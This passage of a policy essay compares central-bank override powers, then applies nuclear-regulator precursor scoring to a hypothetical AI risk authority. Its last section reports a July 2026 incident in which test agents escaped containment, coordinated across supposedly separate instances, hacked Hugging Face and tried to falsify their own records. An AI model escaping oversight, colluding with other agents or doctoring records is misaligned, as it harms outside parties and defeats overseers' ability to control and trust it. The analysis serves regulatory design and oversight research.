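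Some ministers will want a clause that keeps the courts out altogether. It would avoid that uncertainty, but it would leave nobody to enforce the conditions if the government had a firm majority in the legislature.

### Who answers for the results

While an override is in force, the government should answer for what it ordered. Of the four countries' texts, only Australia's is known to state this. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government "accepts responsibility" for the policy and will take whatever action it considers necessary as a result.

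In Britain the same conclusion follows less directly. The Bank has no statutory standard to miss while its objectives are suspended. But section 19 doesn't require ministers to accept responsibility, and it doesn't specify who would write the open letter if inflation left the band during an order. The obvious rule is that the minister writes to Parliament and covers everything the Governor would normally have to cover. In Canada, a specific directive at least shows which decisions were the minister's.

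Under a New Zealand order, ministers answer for choosing the new objective and the committee answers for how well it pursues that objective. This division seems fair as long as the objective is clear enough for outsiders to judge the result.

The harder problem is that interest rates work slowly, so the effects of a three-month order would appear mainly after it had ended and the central bank was back in charge. If the government's responsibility ended with the order, ministers could take credit for cheap loans and escape most of the blame for the inflation, which the Governor would have to explain.

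To prevent this, the expert body could publish two forecasts on the day an order takes effect, one for the policy it prefers and one for the policy that ministers have imposed. Suppose the target is 2%, and a central bank forecasts inflation of 2.1% in eighteen months under its own policy and 2.9% under the order. If inflation is then 3.4%, the minister would have to explain 0.8 points of the 1.4-point miss, and the Governor the other 0.6.

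The central bank would have a reason to exaggerate the damage in its second forecast, and its models might be wrong even if it were honest. Ministers should therefore be free to publish their own estimate on the same day, and an outside reviewer could compare both with the outcome. The split would still be rough, but both sides would have committed themselves before they knew the result, which makes it harder for either to change its account afterwards.

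## What override powers have done in practice

Salib and Skinner reported in 2020 that the British Treasury had never used any of its powers to direct the Bank of England, and no order under section 19 is known since then. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* says that no Australian government has used the override in the Reserve Bank Act 1959. Canada's power to issue a directive also seems to be unused, although this is unconfirmed.

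A central bank that knows ministers can overrule it may change its decisions to avoid being overruled. The power then has an effect that never appears in the record, so the record alone is not enough to conclude that these powers make no difference and that a drafter could leave them out.

### Giving way before an override

In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann published a model of this behaviour. In the model, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but doing so damages it politically. When the two disagree a little, an override isn't worth the damage, and the banker sets policy freely. After an extreme shock they may disagree a lot. The banker then moves towards the government's position, but only far enough that an override isn't worth the damage.

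Suppose the government wants an interest rate of 2%. By overriding the central bank, it gains the square of the distance in percentage points between the bank's rate and 2%, and it loses 4 in the same units. In the model, the government overrides only if it gains more than it loses, so the bank can set a rate up to 2 points away, where the gain is 2², or 4. If the bank would like a rate of 5%, the distance is 3, and the government would gain 9 by overriding and lose only 4. The bank therefore concedes 1 point and sets 4%, and the government does not override it.

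| Rate the bank would like | Government's gain from overriding that rate | Rate the bank sets | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 3% | none |
| 4% | 4 | 4% | none |
| 5% | 9 | 4% | 1 point |
| 7% | 25 | 4% | 3 points |

The bank's rate averages 3.75% over these four cases, but the bank would have chosen rates averaging 4.75%. The government has lowered the average rate by one percentage point without issuing an order.

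The distance the bank can keep is the square root of the cost, so doubling the distance requires four times the cost. Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, derives this step by step in a similar model. She counts only half the squared distance, so in her version a cost of 4 lets the bank keep about 2.8 points. In her model the threat of an override also raises average inflation, because it pulls the bank towards a government that wants extra output.

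The override power is still useful because Lohmann's central banker, like Rogoff's, lets output fall too far after a bad harvest or an oil shock. The threat of an override makes the bank less strict after the worst shocks, when its strictness does the most damage, and doesn't affect its decisions the rest of the time. If ministers lost nothing by overriding the bank, it would do what they want, and if they stood to lose a great deal, it would never give way, however deep the slump.

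The model assumes that the bank knows what the government wants. Geraats notes that overrides could occur if the bank were unsure, so an actual override may mean only that the bank misjudged how far it had to move. The model also assumes that the bank would rather concede than be overruled, but a stubborn governor might prefer to make ministers overrule the bank publicly and take the blame.

In Geraats's model, ministers who see a high interest rate may not be able to tell whether the bank is being too strict or has seen inflationary pressure that they haven't. That doubt makes them more reluctant to intervene, and it can give the bank some independence even when overriding it carries no penalty. Frank explanation letters could weaken this protection by reducing the doubt. Geraats suggests that the Federal Reserve's deliberately obscure methods after October 1979 helped to keep Congress from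 intervening while the Fed brought inflation down.

Doubt about what the bank is trying to achieve, by contrast, leaves it less room to act without being overridden. A letter therefore protects the committee by making its aims clear, but takes away some of that protection if it also sets out everything the committee knows about the economy. Secrecy is a bad solution, for the reasons given earlier about private reports. Geraats advises governments to secure the bank's independence first and then insist on openness. In her model, this means giving the government more to lose from an override before requiring the bank to explain itself fully.

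### Who makes an override costly

Lohmann's model, in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), includes an "audience cost" for ministers who dismiss or overrule a central banker. Voters may turn against the ministers, unions and employers may expect more inflation and settle on higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad.

Voters can impose the heaviest penalty, but Lohmann thinks they react crudely. They notice a dismissal because it makes the front page, but few will follow an argument about why it was justified. Specialists such as bank economists and wage negotiators can tell a good reason from a bad one, but there are too few of them to decide an election. Her example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which regularly missed its target for money growth. It explained each miss to specialists, and its reputation didn't suffer.

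She concludes that a well-designed institution needs an audience that punishes ministers for unjustified interference but excuses them in a real emergency. If specialists excused an override in a crisis, the penalty for it in the example might fall from 4 to 1, and the bank would have to stay within 1 point of the government's position instead of 2.

During the financial crisis of 2007–08, the British Chancellor, Alistair Darling, asked officials whether he could direct the Bank of England's emergency lending under the Treasury's general power in the Bank of England Act 1946. They told him it might be legally possible, but he decided against it because he thought a public row with the Governor, Mervyn King, would be disastrous at that moment. His successor, George Osborne, later said that overruling the Governor in the middle of a crisis would have made the chaos seem worse. Salib and Skinner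 found no public sign that the Treasury seriously considered using its separate power over monetary policy, section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, during the crisis.

For Darling, the emergency made an override more damaging. If a crisis raised that damage from 4 to 16, the bank could stay 4 points away from what ministers wanted without being overridden, when they thought its mistakes were most dangerous. Parliament responded in 2012 with a narrower power for crises. Following its agreed procedure should look less like a quarrel, but no Chancellor is known to have used it.

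### The Coyne affair in Canada

Canada had no directive power when its government came into conflict with James Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada since 1955. The details given here are unconfirmed. From 1959 Coyne kept credit tight while unemployment rose, and he gave speeches arguing that Canadians relied too much on foreign capital. John Diefenbaker's Conservative government wanted faster growth. But its finance minister, Donald Fleming, had said publicly that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, and he had no legal means to change the policy.

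In May 1961, about seven months before Coyne's term was due to end, Fleming asked him to resign. Coyne refused. Much of the public argument was about a $25,000 annual pension that the Bank's directors had approved for him, just as Trump's stated complaint about Lisa Cook concerned her mortgages. The government then introduced a bill to declare Coyne's post vacant. The Conservative majority in the House of Commons passed it without letting him put his case to a committee. The opposition Liberals had the majority in the Senate, where a committee heard him and senators rejected the bill in July. Coyne resigned the next day and said the Senate had vindicated him.

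His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on terms that he made public. The Bank would normally be responsible for monetary policy. If the government disagreed seriously enough, it would have to tell the Bank in writing what policy to follow, and a Governor who couldn't carry out that policy in good conscience would resign. Parliament turned the written instruction into the directive power of 1967.

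The affair is good evidence that a government without a formal override may resort to something worse. Fleming could change the Bank's policy only by removing its governor, so Canadians heard more about his pension than about unemployment. Until then, ministers had also been able to blame the Bank for a policy they said they couldn't control.

Rasminsky's terms allowed ministers to override the Governor but made doing so politically difficult. Ministers would have to put their names to the new policy, and might have to find a new Governor that week. In Lohmann's model, deterrents this strong would produce a long period without directives. But such a period could also mean that later Governors remembered what had happened to Coyne and gave way earlier, or that they agreed with their finance ministers most of the time. Canada's history alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

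### Australia's attempt to repeal its override

In April 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia advised the government to repeal its power to override the Bank. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the advice and included the repeal in a bill. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* summarises the reasons one of the reviewers, Gordon de Brouwer, gave to senators. He said that no government had used the power, that comparable countries didn't have one, and that it belonged mainly to ministers when it ought to belong to Parliament. He also said repeal would fit with the review's other proposals for a more open and accountable Bank. The review had added that ministers might undermine the Bank by threatening to use the power.

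The first of these is the weakest because, if Lohmann is right, a power will go unused whether it strongly influences a central bank or everyone ignores it. The lack of orders is therefore no reason to keep the power or to repeal it. Ian Macfarlane, Governor from 1996 to 2006, told the senators that people at the top of the Bank had talked about the power a lot and were very conscious of it. His testimony is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that an unused override affects anybody, although he didn't describe a decision that it had changed.

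The comparison with other countries was selective. A Treasury official said that Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union have no override. But Britain and Canada both have one, and New Zealand belongs on the list only if replacing the central bank's objective doesn't count as an override.

De Brouwer had a stronger argument when he complained that ministers could act without Parliament's approval. But that complaint supports adding a parliamentary vote, as the British did, at least as strongly as it supports abolishing the power.

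The reviewers' fear of threats is also reasonable in theory, since the power works through threats in Lohmann's model. But they don't seem to have given an example of one, and de Brouwer agreed that the Bank was independent with the power in place. Peter Costello, who was Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, said that nobody at international meetings had ever questioned the Bank's independence because of the power. Private threats would be hard to discover, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that none were made.

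The opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties wanted to keep the power as a last resort. Macfarlane thought it would be valuable once or twice a century, when the Bank and the government had a major disagreement they couldn't settle. He had in mind a conflict in the early 1930s. As the economist Steven Hamilton told the same inquiry, the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to expand government spending, and the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend the money. The government had no way to overrule him.

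This precedent helps the Coalition less than it seems to. A slump as deep as the Depression is the kind of extreme shock for which Lohmann would want the bank to give way. But the dispute was about lending to the government, and preventing such loans is a main reason to have an independent central bank in ordinary times. The precedent shows that a serious deadlock can happen, but not whether ministers would use an override well.

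Macfarlane also predicted that without the power, a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. Costello added that the new law might not require both sides to publish their positions. The Coyne affair supports their argument, since Fleming responded to a deadlock with a bill aimed at Coyne alone. De Brouwer replied that Parliament could always legislate. That is true, but a government that couldn't pass a bill through the Senate would then have no override. Hamilton pointed out that ministers might get the Governor sacked and the board would still set the same interest rate.

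Costello and Macfarlane were defending an arrangement they had worked under for a decade. In 1996 the government and the Bank had published a joint statement saying that the override's demanding procedure reinforced the Bank's independence. Their evidence is still useful because a Governor and a Treasurer might be expected to disagree about a power that one holds over the other. Michele Bullock, the Governor in 2024, said she was agnostic about the override.

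The Greens wanted to keep the power for nearly the opposite reason. They are understood to have argued that elected politicians should have the final say over interest rates, and to have offered in September 2024 to support the bill if Chalmers used the override to cut rates. He refused. These details are unconfirmed. Matt Grudnoff of The Australia Institute, a think tank, similarly told senators that an elected government should prevail over an unelected board because the government is responsible to the people.

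The Greens' demand for a rate cut is the best evidence for the review's fears, because they wanted an emergency power used for an ordinary disagreement. Early that year, inflation had been more than 1.6 percentage points above the midpoint of the Bank's target range. But Chalmers would have had to sign the order and answer for the inflation, and he refused, which is how an audience cost is supposed to work. The Greens would have faced much less blame, since they weren't in government. A drafter should therefore worry most about a minority government that needs such a party's votes, because the party can demand an override and leave ministers to take the blame.

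Chalmers didn't have a majority in the Senate, and the Coalition and the Greens both opposed repeal. The government dropped the repeal, and Parliament passed the other reforms in November 2024.

### Written powers and private pressure

Richard Denniss, also of The Australia Institute, warned that repeal could make the Bank less independent, because senior ministers would pressure board members in private instead. Salib and Skinner see the same danger in the United States.

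Skinner and Salib's *Executive Override of Central Banks in the United States and the United Kingdom* gives three examples of presidents pressing the Federal Reserve. Lyndon Johnson told its chair, William McChesney Martin, that American soldiers were dying in Vietnam and Martin wouldn't print the money Johnson needed. In 1971 Richard Nixon was recorded telling Martin's successor, Arthur Burns, to give the rate-setting committee a kick. Donald Trump publicly attacked Jerome Powell for raising rates.

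This kind of pressure has no time limit and needs no vote in Congress. How well it works depends on the people involved, and Salib and Skinner think some Fed chairs resisted it while others didn't. The public may not learn about a private conversation for decades, until someone publishes a memoir or an archive opens its files. By contrast, the Treasury Committee has said it would expect to question both the Chancellor and the Governor urgently if a British minister used section 19.

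The comparison is weak because Britain may have had private pressure too. We know about Nixon's remarks because he recorded them. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently only since 1997, and many of the British memoirs and official papers haven't appeared yet. A formal override power also doesn't stop a Chancellor from telephoning the Governor, and the call may carry more weight if both know about the power.

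Whether a written override power protects the expert body probably depends on how hard the power is to use. The 1946 power has almost no conditions, and ministers don't have to publish a direction. When Salib and Skinner wrote, the public might not have known if a Chancellor had used it, although Osborne said in 2011 that his predecessors hadn't. In Lohmann's terms, ministers lose little by giving a secret order, so a bank under that power could depart only slightly from what they wanted. Section 19 has stricter conditions, so a threat to use it over an ordinary rate rise would be hard to believe.

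A broad power also encourages other people to demand its use. In 1953 a British MP wanted the Treasury to order the Bank to speed up its new banknotes so that they would carry the Queen's portrait by her coronation. In 1995 others wanted the Treasury to make the Governor give evidence about the collapse of Barings, a London bank. Salib and Skinner found far less pressure on the Treasury to use its narrower powers. A minister with a narrow power can say that he has no authority to act. Chalmers couldn't easily say that to the Greens, because the Australian power covers almost any disagreement about what is best for the country.

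### When politicians cannot agree

Some central banks may be safe from an override mainly because politicians disagree with one another. Mabbett and Schelkle (2019), in *Independent or lonely?*, apply this idea to the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. In the United States, the president and both chambers of Congress normally have to agree to a law that reverses the Fed's policy, so any one of them that supports the policy can usually block the others. Disagreement among many governments protects the European Central Bank in the same way. A British government with a majority faces few such obstacles, so the Bank of England has to rely more on the reaction of financial markets and other audiences.

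The Canadian and Australian disputes both fit this argument. In Canada, a Senate controlled by another party stopped the government from removing Coyne by law. In Australia, a divided Parliament prevented ministers from giving up a power over the central bank. Disagreement tends to preserve existing rules, whether or not they protect the expert body.

Divided government also protects the Fed only from actions that need agreement between the president and Congress. A president doesn't need Congress to criticise the Fed chair or to order an investigation of a governor. Much of the protection disappears if one party wins the presidency and both chambers and its members agree about interest rates, so a drafter who relied on divided government alone would be relying on election results.

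Mabbett and Schelkle make the more original point that divided politicians may also fail to help the central bank. In a banking crisis the finance ministry should deal with insolvent banks, because that takes public money, while the central bank lends to sound banks that are short of cash. If politicians can't agree to spend the money, the central bank must either lend much more than it thinks wise or let the financial system collapse. Mabbett and Schelkle call this loneliness, a word they take from Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, one of the designers of the European Central Bank, who warned against confusing it with independence.

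Mabbett and Schelkle found that central banks in this position sometimes insisted on the legal limits of their own powers in order to force politicians to act, much as a driver in a game of chicken might claim that the steering wheel is stuck. Their study is exploratory and covers three institutions, which also differ in size and in the currencies they issue. Still, drafters tend to worry about ministers interfering too much and overlook the risk that they will do nothing. If an expert body will need money or new laws in an emergency, a rule that only stops politicians from interfering is incomplete.

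### What can be learned from an unused power

If Macfarlane is right that a government needs an override once or twice a century, long periods without one are unsurprising. His estimate implies a 1% or 2% chance of a serious enough conflict each year, assuming the years are independent. The chance of no such conflict in the 28 years since the British Act is then about 75% at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. For Australia's 65 years up to 2024, the figures are 52% and 27%. The absence of overrides is therefore compatible with ministers being willing to use the power in a bad enough crisis, but it doesn't show how well the power would work.

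The British and Australian cases are evidence against the fear that ministers will casually issue orders whenever rates are unpopular. Both governments have had plenty of opportunities. Since 2021 the Bank of England has raised rates sharply during a squeeze on household incomes, and no Chancellor has used section 19 to stop it. But ministers may have got some of what they wanted by choosing committee members or talking to the Governor, neither of which would count as an override.

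Lohmann's model is hard to test for the same reason. A record without overrides fits the model, but it also fits a bank that ignored the government entirely. The model also predicts, more specifically, that the bank will concede nothing in a small disagreement, and will concede more as the disagreement grows beyond a certain size. If a committee leaned towards ministers even in small disagreements, the cause would probably be something else, such as members hoping for another term.

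Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing what the bank's staff advised, what ministers are known to have wanted and what the committee decided. They would need many decisions, and would have to consider that ministers might have persuaded the committee with a good argument. A change in the law would help because they could compare decisions made before and after it. They could have done this in Australia if Parliament had repealed the override power.

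The law could make this research easier by requiring the expert body to keep a dated record of every approach from a minister or adviser about a pending decision, and to publish it after a fixed delay, perhaps two years. The body could publish its staff's written advice at the same time. Readers could then see whether the committee departed from that advice after a minister called, even if the government never issued an order.

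## Deciding when an AI risk authority has missed its target

The rules for central banks all start with a published figure, but an AI risk authority would have no such figure. The catastrophe it exists to prevent may never happen, and if it does, there may be no survivors to write the letter explaining the missed target.

Suppose politicians set their risk tolerance, the level of risk they will accept, at a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe per year. The number is illustrative, and they would also have to define a catastrophe. Whoever drafts the rules then needs some observation that would show, while there is still time to act, that the risk is probably above the tolerance.

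### What a clean record proves

If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, it's easy to work out how often a decade would pass without a catastrophe:

| True risk per year | Chance of ten years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% |
| 26 in 100 | 5% |

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%, which is 2,600 times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If the risk were higher than 26%, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Ruling out any risk above the tolerance would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself 30,000 times is about 5%. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, although AI systems change within months.

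By the same arithmetic, a decade without a catastrophe should barely change a sceptic's mind. Someone who starts out thinking that annual risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to about 52%.

Human extinction is a still harder case. Anyone who looks back will find that it hasn't happened, so the clean record may be even weaker evidence than the table suggests. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker, but a drafter doesn't need to settle that because the record is nearly useless either way.

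Nuclear regulators have a milder version of this problem. A hundred similar reactors would take three centuries to build up 30,000 reactor-years, which is still far too slow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, therefore studies precursors, events that did not cause a catastrophe but removed some of the protections against one.

### How the NRC scores near misses

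In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) dates the NRC's precursor programme to 1979, four years after the first study of reactor accident probabilities. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. Its staff discard the minor ones and use computer models of each plant to estimate how close the rest came to damaging the reactor core.

For a sudden event, the score is the probability of core damage given that the event has happened. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power. The core is then in danger only if both emergency generators fail and the crew can't restore power in time. If each generator fails 1 time in 50, independently of the other, and the crew fails 1 time in 100, the score is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/100, or 4 in a million. The NRC's models are far more detailed, but the NRC also scored a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 in July 2024 at 4 in a million.

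A fault can also count when nothing else goes wrong. The score is then the extra probability of core damage over the time the fault lasted. At the Catawba plant, for example, a fan that ventilated an emergency generator had a defective controller for 274 days.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out three thresholds:

| Score | What the NRC calls it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | Precursor |
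| 1 in 10,000 or more | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor |

Some plants have a higher minimum threshold for sudden events. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor, and analysts scored the event at 6 in a million. They didn't count it as a precursor because Waterford's own threshold for sudden events was 18 in a million. Exceptions like this are defensible if the regulator publishes them before the event.

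The scores give regulators much more to learn from than accidents do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that the programme evaluated for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 scored above 1 in a million and 26 scored above 1 in 1,000. Only one American nuclear power plant, Three Mile Island, had a core meltdown in those years.

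*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection. Two of the ten results were still preliminary. The decade from 2015 to 2024 produced 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A rule based on the number of precursors would therefore give a poor picture of the danger. These figures may be out of date, because the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

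The NRC must also report to Congress every year on "abnormal occurrences", events it judges significant for public health or safety. A reactor event counts as one if it scores 1 in 1,000 or more. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for the 2025 fiscal year lists nine, including four errors in medical treatment and a lost radiography source, but none at a commercial nuclear power plant.

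The NRC also judges its own performance by that threshold. NRC (1999) reports a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, and the current indicator is zero. This is a useful precedent for an AI risk authority because it is a numerical target for a disaster that regulators hope never to see. But the NRC wrote the goal into its own strategic plan, so it is a weaker precedent for a target set by politicians.

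### Adding up a year of near misses

The NRC also adds the scores into a yearly index of precursor risk. NRC (1998) describes comparing this index with the plants' own estimates of how often their cores would be damaged. An AI risk authority could compare a similar total with its tolerance.

Suppose the authority records four precursors in a year. Three each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and the fourth has a 2 in 10,000 chance. The three smaller chances add up to 0.3 in 10,000, which brings the total to 2.3 in 10,000. This is more than twice the tolerance, so a letter is due.

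The total is the number of catastrophes that the year's events would have caused on average, which is almost the same as the probability of at least one when the values are this low. It is a fair estimate of the annual risk only if the authority hears of every precursor, scores each one correctly and doesn't count the same danger twice. It also leaves out any catastrophe that would happen without smaller failures first. If such a catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk would be ten times the tolerance, yet the total could still be zero every year. A high total is therefore good evidence of a miss, but a low one can't show that the authority has met its target.

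One year is also a small sample. Suppose the three small precursors are typical of every year, but the large one happens only once a decade on average. The true annual risk is then 0.3 plus a tenth of 2, or 0.5 in 10,000, which is within the tolerance. The authority would still have to write a letter about once every ten years, which is acceptable. For anything more serious, such as a formal review, a five-year average would be safer. One large precursor in five years would bring the average to 0.7 in 10,000, and two would bring it to 1.1.

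The scores would be the biggest weakness. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true total in the example could be anywhere from 0.23 to 23 in 10,000. The NRC has decades of data on pumps and generators, and its calculation stops at core damage, which may release little radiation. Scoring an AI incident means estimating the whole path to a catastrophe, and nobody has a tested model of that path.

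A real incident illustrates the difficulty. Cotra (2026), who investigated it, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with AI misbehaviour known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". An analyst can't add this judgement of severity to the sum, because an event can be more than halfway to a disaster and still be very unlikely to end in one. One expert might give the incident a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, which would use up ten years of the tolerance, while another might give it 1 in a million, which would use up a hundredth of one year's.

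A drafter could ask for less precise scores. The NRC sorts inspection findings into colour bands, each covering a factor of ten, with red for scores of 1 in 10,000 or more. If a single AI incident in the equivalent of the red band were enough to require a letter, the scorers would only have to agree on the power of ten. They should still publish the range of their individual scores so that readers can see when they disagree.

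### Four triggers and the July 2026 incident

Besides precursors, three conditions could trigger an explanation: a developer crosses a capability threshold without the required safeguards, the authority raises its risk estimate, or the estimate becomes too old to rely on. The incident that Cotra helped to investigate shows how early each might have done so.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents running on two of those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and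 said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, for an outside assessment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the incident was at most a precursor.

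If a precursor is used to judge whether the authority has missed its target, the result depends on how minor an event the developer has to report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. By 26 May, agents in training had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to suspicious activity in a test, but they let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and they shut the service down. Tests resumed on 7 July.

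If the law had required a report of every containment failure, the authority could have received reports 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach began. Each failure might have scored too low to require a letter. But three in six weeks would have given the authority good reason to ask OpenAI whether they had a common cause, and to treat them as one long-lasting fault if they did. If the law had required reports only of harm to outsiders, the authority would have received nothing from OpenAI before 20 July, a week after the breach ended.

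Under a **capability threshold**, the authority must explain itself if an AI system reaches a stated level of ability before its developer has put the matching safeguards in place. A threshold that applied only to products on sale would have missed this case, because the model behind most of the activity was for internal research. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. By 7 July, a threshold covering internal use could have triggered the duty to explain, but only if somebody already knew how capable the models were, which the tests were meant to find out.

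A drafter could avoid this circularity by presuming that a new model is above the threshold until tests show otherwise. The developer would then have to run those tests in an environment secure enough to contain a dangerous model. I have not confirmed which thresholds existing AI laws and company policies contain, so a drafter should check them before writing new ones.

**A revised estimate.** The most direct trigger is an estimate of annual risk above the tolerance. In July, this would probably have been the slowest trigger. The outside investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, went back twice in August and published on 26 August. Cotra says she was initially wrong about the number of agents and their goals, and that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day that the agents had tried to falsify their own records. An estimate made in the first fortnight would not have accounted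 for those attempts. The authority should therefore publish a provisional figure soon after a serious incident and replace it when the investigators finish.

The authority also owes an explanation when it has no current risk estimate. With a time limit alone, whether the estimate expired before the breach would have depended on when it was made. A six-month limit on an estimate from 1 February, for example, would have run out on 1 August, after the breach. The rule would have worked better if a major change in the technology also made the estimate expire. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which was a clear reason to estimate the risk again before testing began.

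| Trigger | Earliest date it could have operated | What that would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor, any containment failure | About 26 May | Staff who reported a failure that had harmed nobody |
| Precursor, harm to outsiders | 20 July | OpenAI linking its agents to the breach |
| Capability threshold | 7 July | A rule covering internal tests, and a presumption of danger |
| Revised estimate | After 20 July, more likely late August | Investigators with access to OpenAI's records |
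| Stale estimate | Before testing began | A rule that a major new model ends the old estimate |

These dates make the rules look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because anyone writing a rule after an incident knows which warnings mattered. OpenAI makes this point when it says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. A real authority would receive many reports of small failures that never led to a serious incident.

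The precursor total and the revised estimate can both be compared directly with the tolerance. A stale estimate or an unguarded capability only shows that the authority doesn't know whether it is within the tolerance. It should have to explain that too, or it could avoid missing its target by never estimating the risk. But developers release models so often that a letter for each one would soon become a formality. The authority could have a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, to update its estimate before a developer first uses a major new model, and would have to write a letter only if it missed that deadline or the new estimate exceeded the tolerance.

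### How an authority could avoid a miss on paper

An authority that estimates its own risk can stay within the tolerance by choosing slightly low inputs. Suppose analysts multiply five uncertain numbers together, and the honest estimate is 1.5 in 10,000. If they reduce each number by 10%, the result falls to about 0.9 in 10,000 and no letter is due. No single reduction would look dishonest, and the analysts might not even notice that they had chosen a low value all five times.

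If a central bank biases its forecasts, people can check them against actual inflation within a year or two. The AI risk authority's estimates could not be checked this way, because the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 99.9% whether the true risk is 1.5 or 0.9 in 10,000 a year.

The NRC has a conflict of interest of this kind because its staff score the events by which it judges its own safety record. That gives them a reason to prefer a score just under 1 in 1,000 to one just over it. The published reports show no sign that staff have let this affect their scores, and it would be hard for them to do so unnoticed because the NRC publishes its thresholds, its final analyses and a searchable database of every precursor.

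Interpreting the results leaves more room for generosity. Hunter found no statistically significant rise in precursors over the decade, and took this as a sign that operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight were effective. But 74 events are too few to support much confidence. With that many events, a standard trend test would detect a 50% rise in the frequency of precursors between 2015 and 2024 only about one time in five, and would miss even a doubling about half the time. Hunter also reports 16 precursors involving failed emergency generators in three years, which equals the highest three-year count in the programme's history, although that trend wasn't statistically significant either.

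The authority could also find fewer precursors by looking less hard. About half of the NRC's precursors in that decade came from inspection findings, so cutting inspections could make the plants appear safer. An AI risk authority should publish the number of inspections alongside the number of precursors, and should be suspicious of a developer that reports no precursors.

Even honest officials can overlook a report they already have. In July 2023 a Missouri hospital told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a cancer patient had received radioactive iodine before anyone knew she was pregnant. The exposure was more than six times the threshold for an abnormal occurrence, but NRC staff didn't identify it as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. They have since arranged to check their database more often. A drafter should give the AI risk authority a deadline for scoring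 each report, and let the developer or an outsider ask for a score if the authority misses it.

### Who could measure the risk instead

An AI risk authority could rely on a separate measurement office, as the Bank of England relies on the ONS. Developers would report incidents to both bodies. The office would score the incidents and publish the annual total, and the authority would choose rules to keep that total down. The authority could publish its own estimate if it disagreed, but the office's figure would determine whether a letter was due.

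The Hugging Face investigation shows what such an office would need. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

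OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, but virtually everything they read dated from 7 July or later. On either account, the inquiry left out the failures in May and OpenAI's own handling of the incident. An office that had to score precursors would have needed to examine both.

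The investigators acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will have this worry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to have deep access and to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the investigators' report on the forum LessWrong suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators once an incident reaches a set severity, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

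Compulsory access seems necessary if an investigation's result is to decide whether a public body has missed its target. However, staff who expect an official investigation may write less down. The law could reduce this problem by counting a prompt report in the developer's favour and by penalising concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

An independent office could still produce inaccurate estimates. Its analysts might come from the same few companies and share those companies' assumptions, or they might exaggerate the risk to justify a larger budget. Several panels could score each serious incident without seeing one another's answers, and the office could then publish the results.

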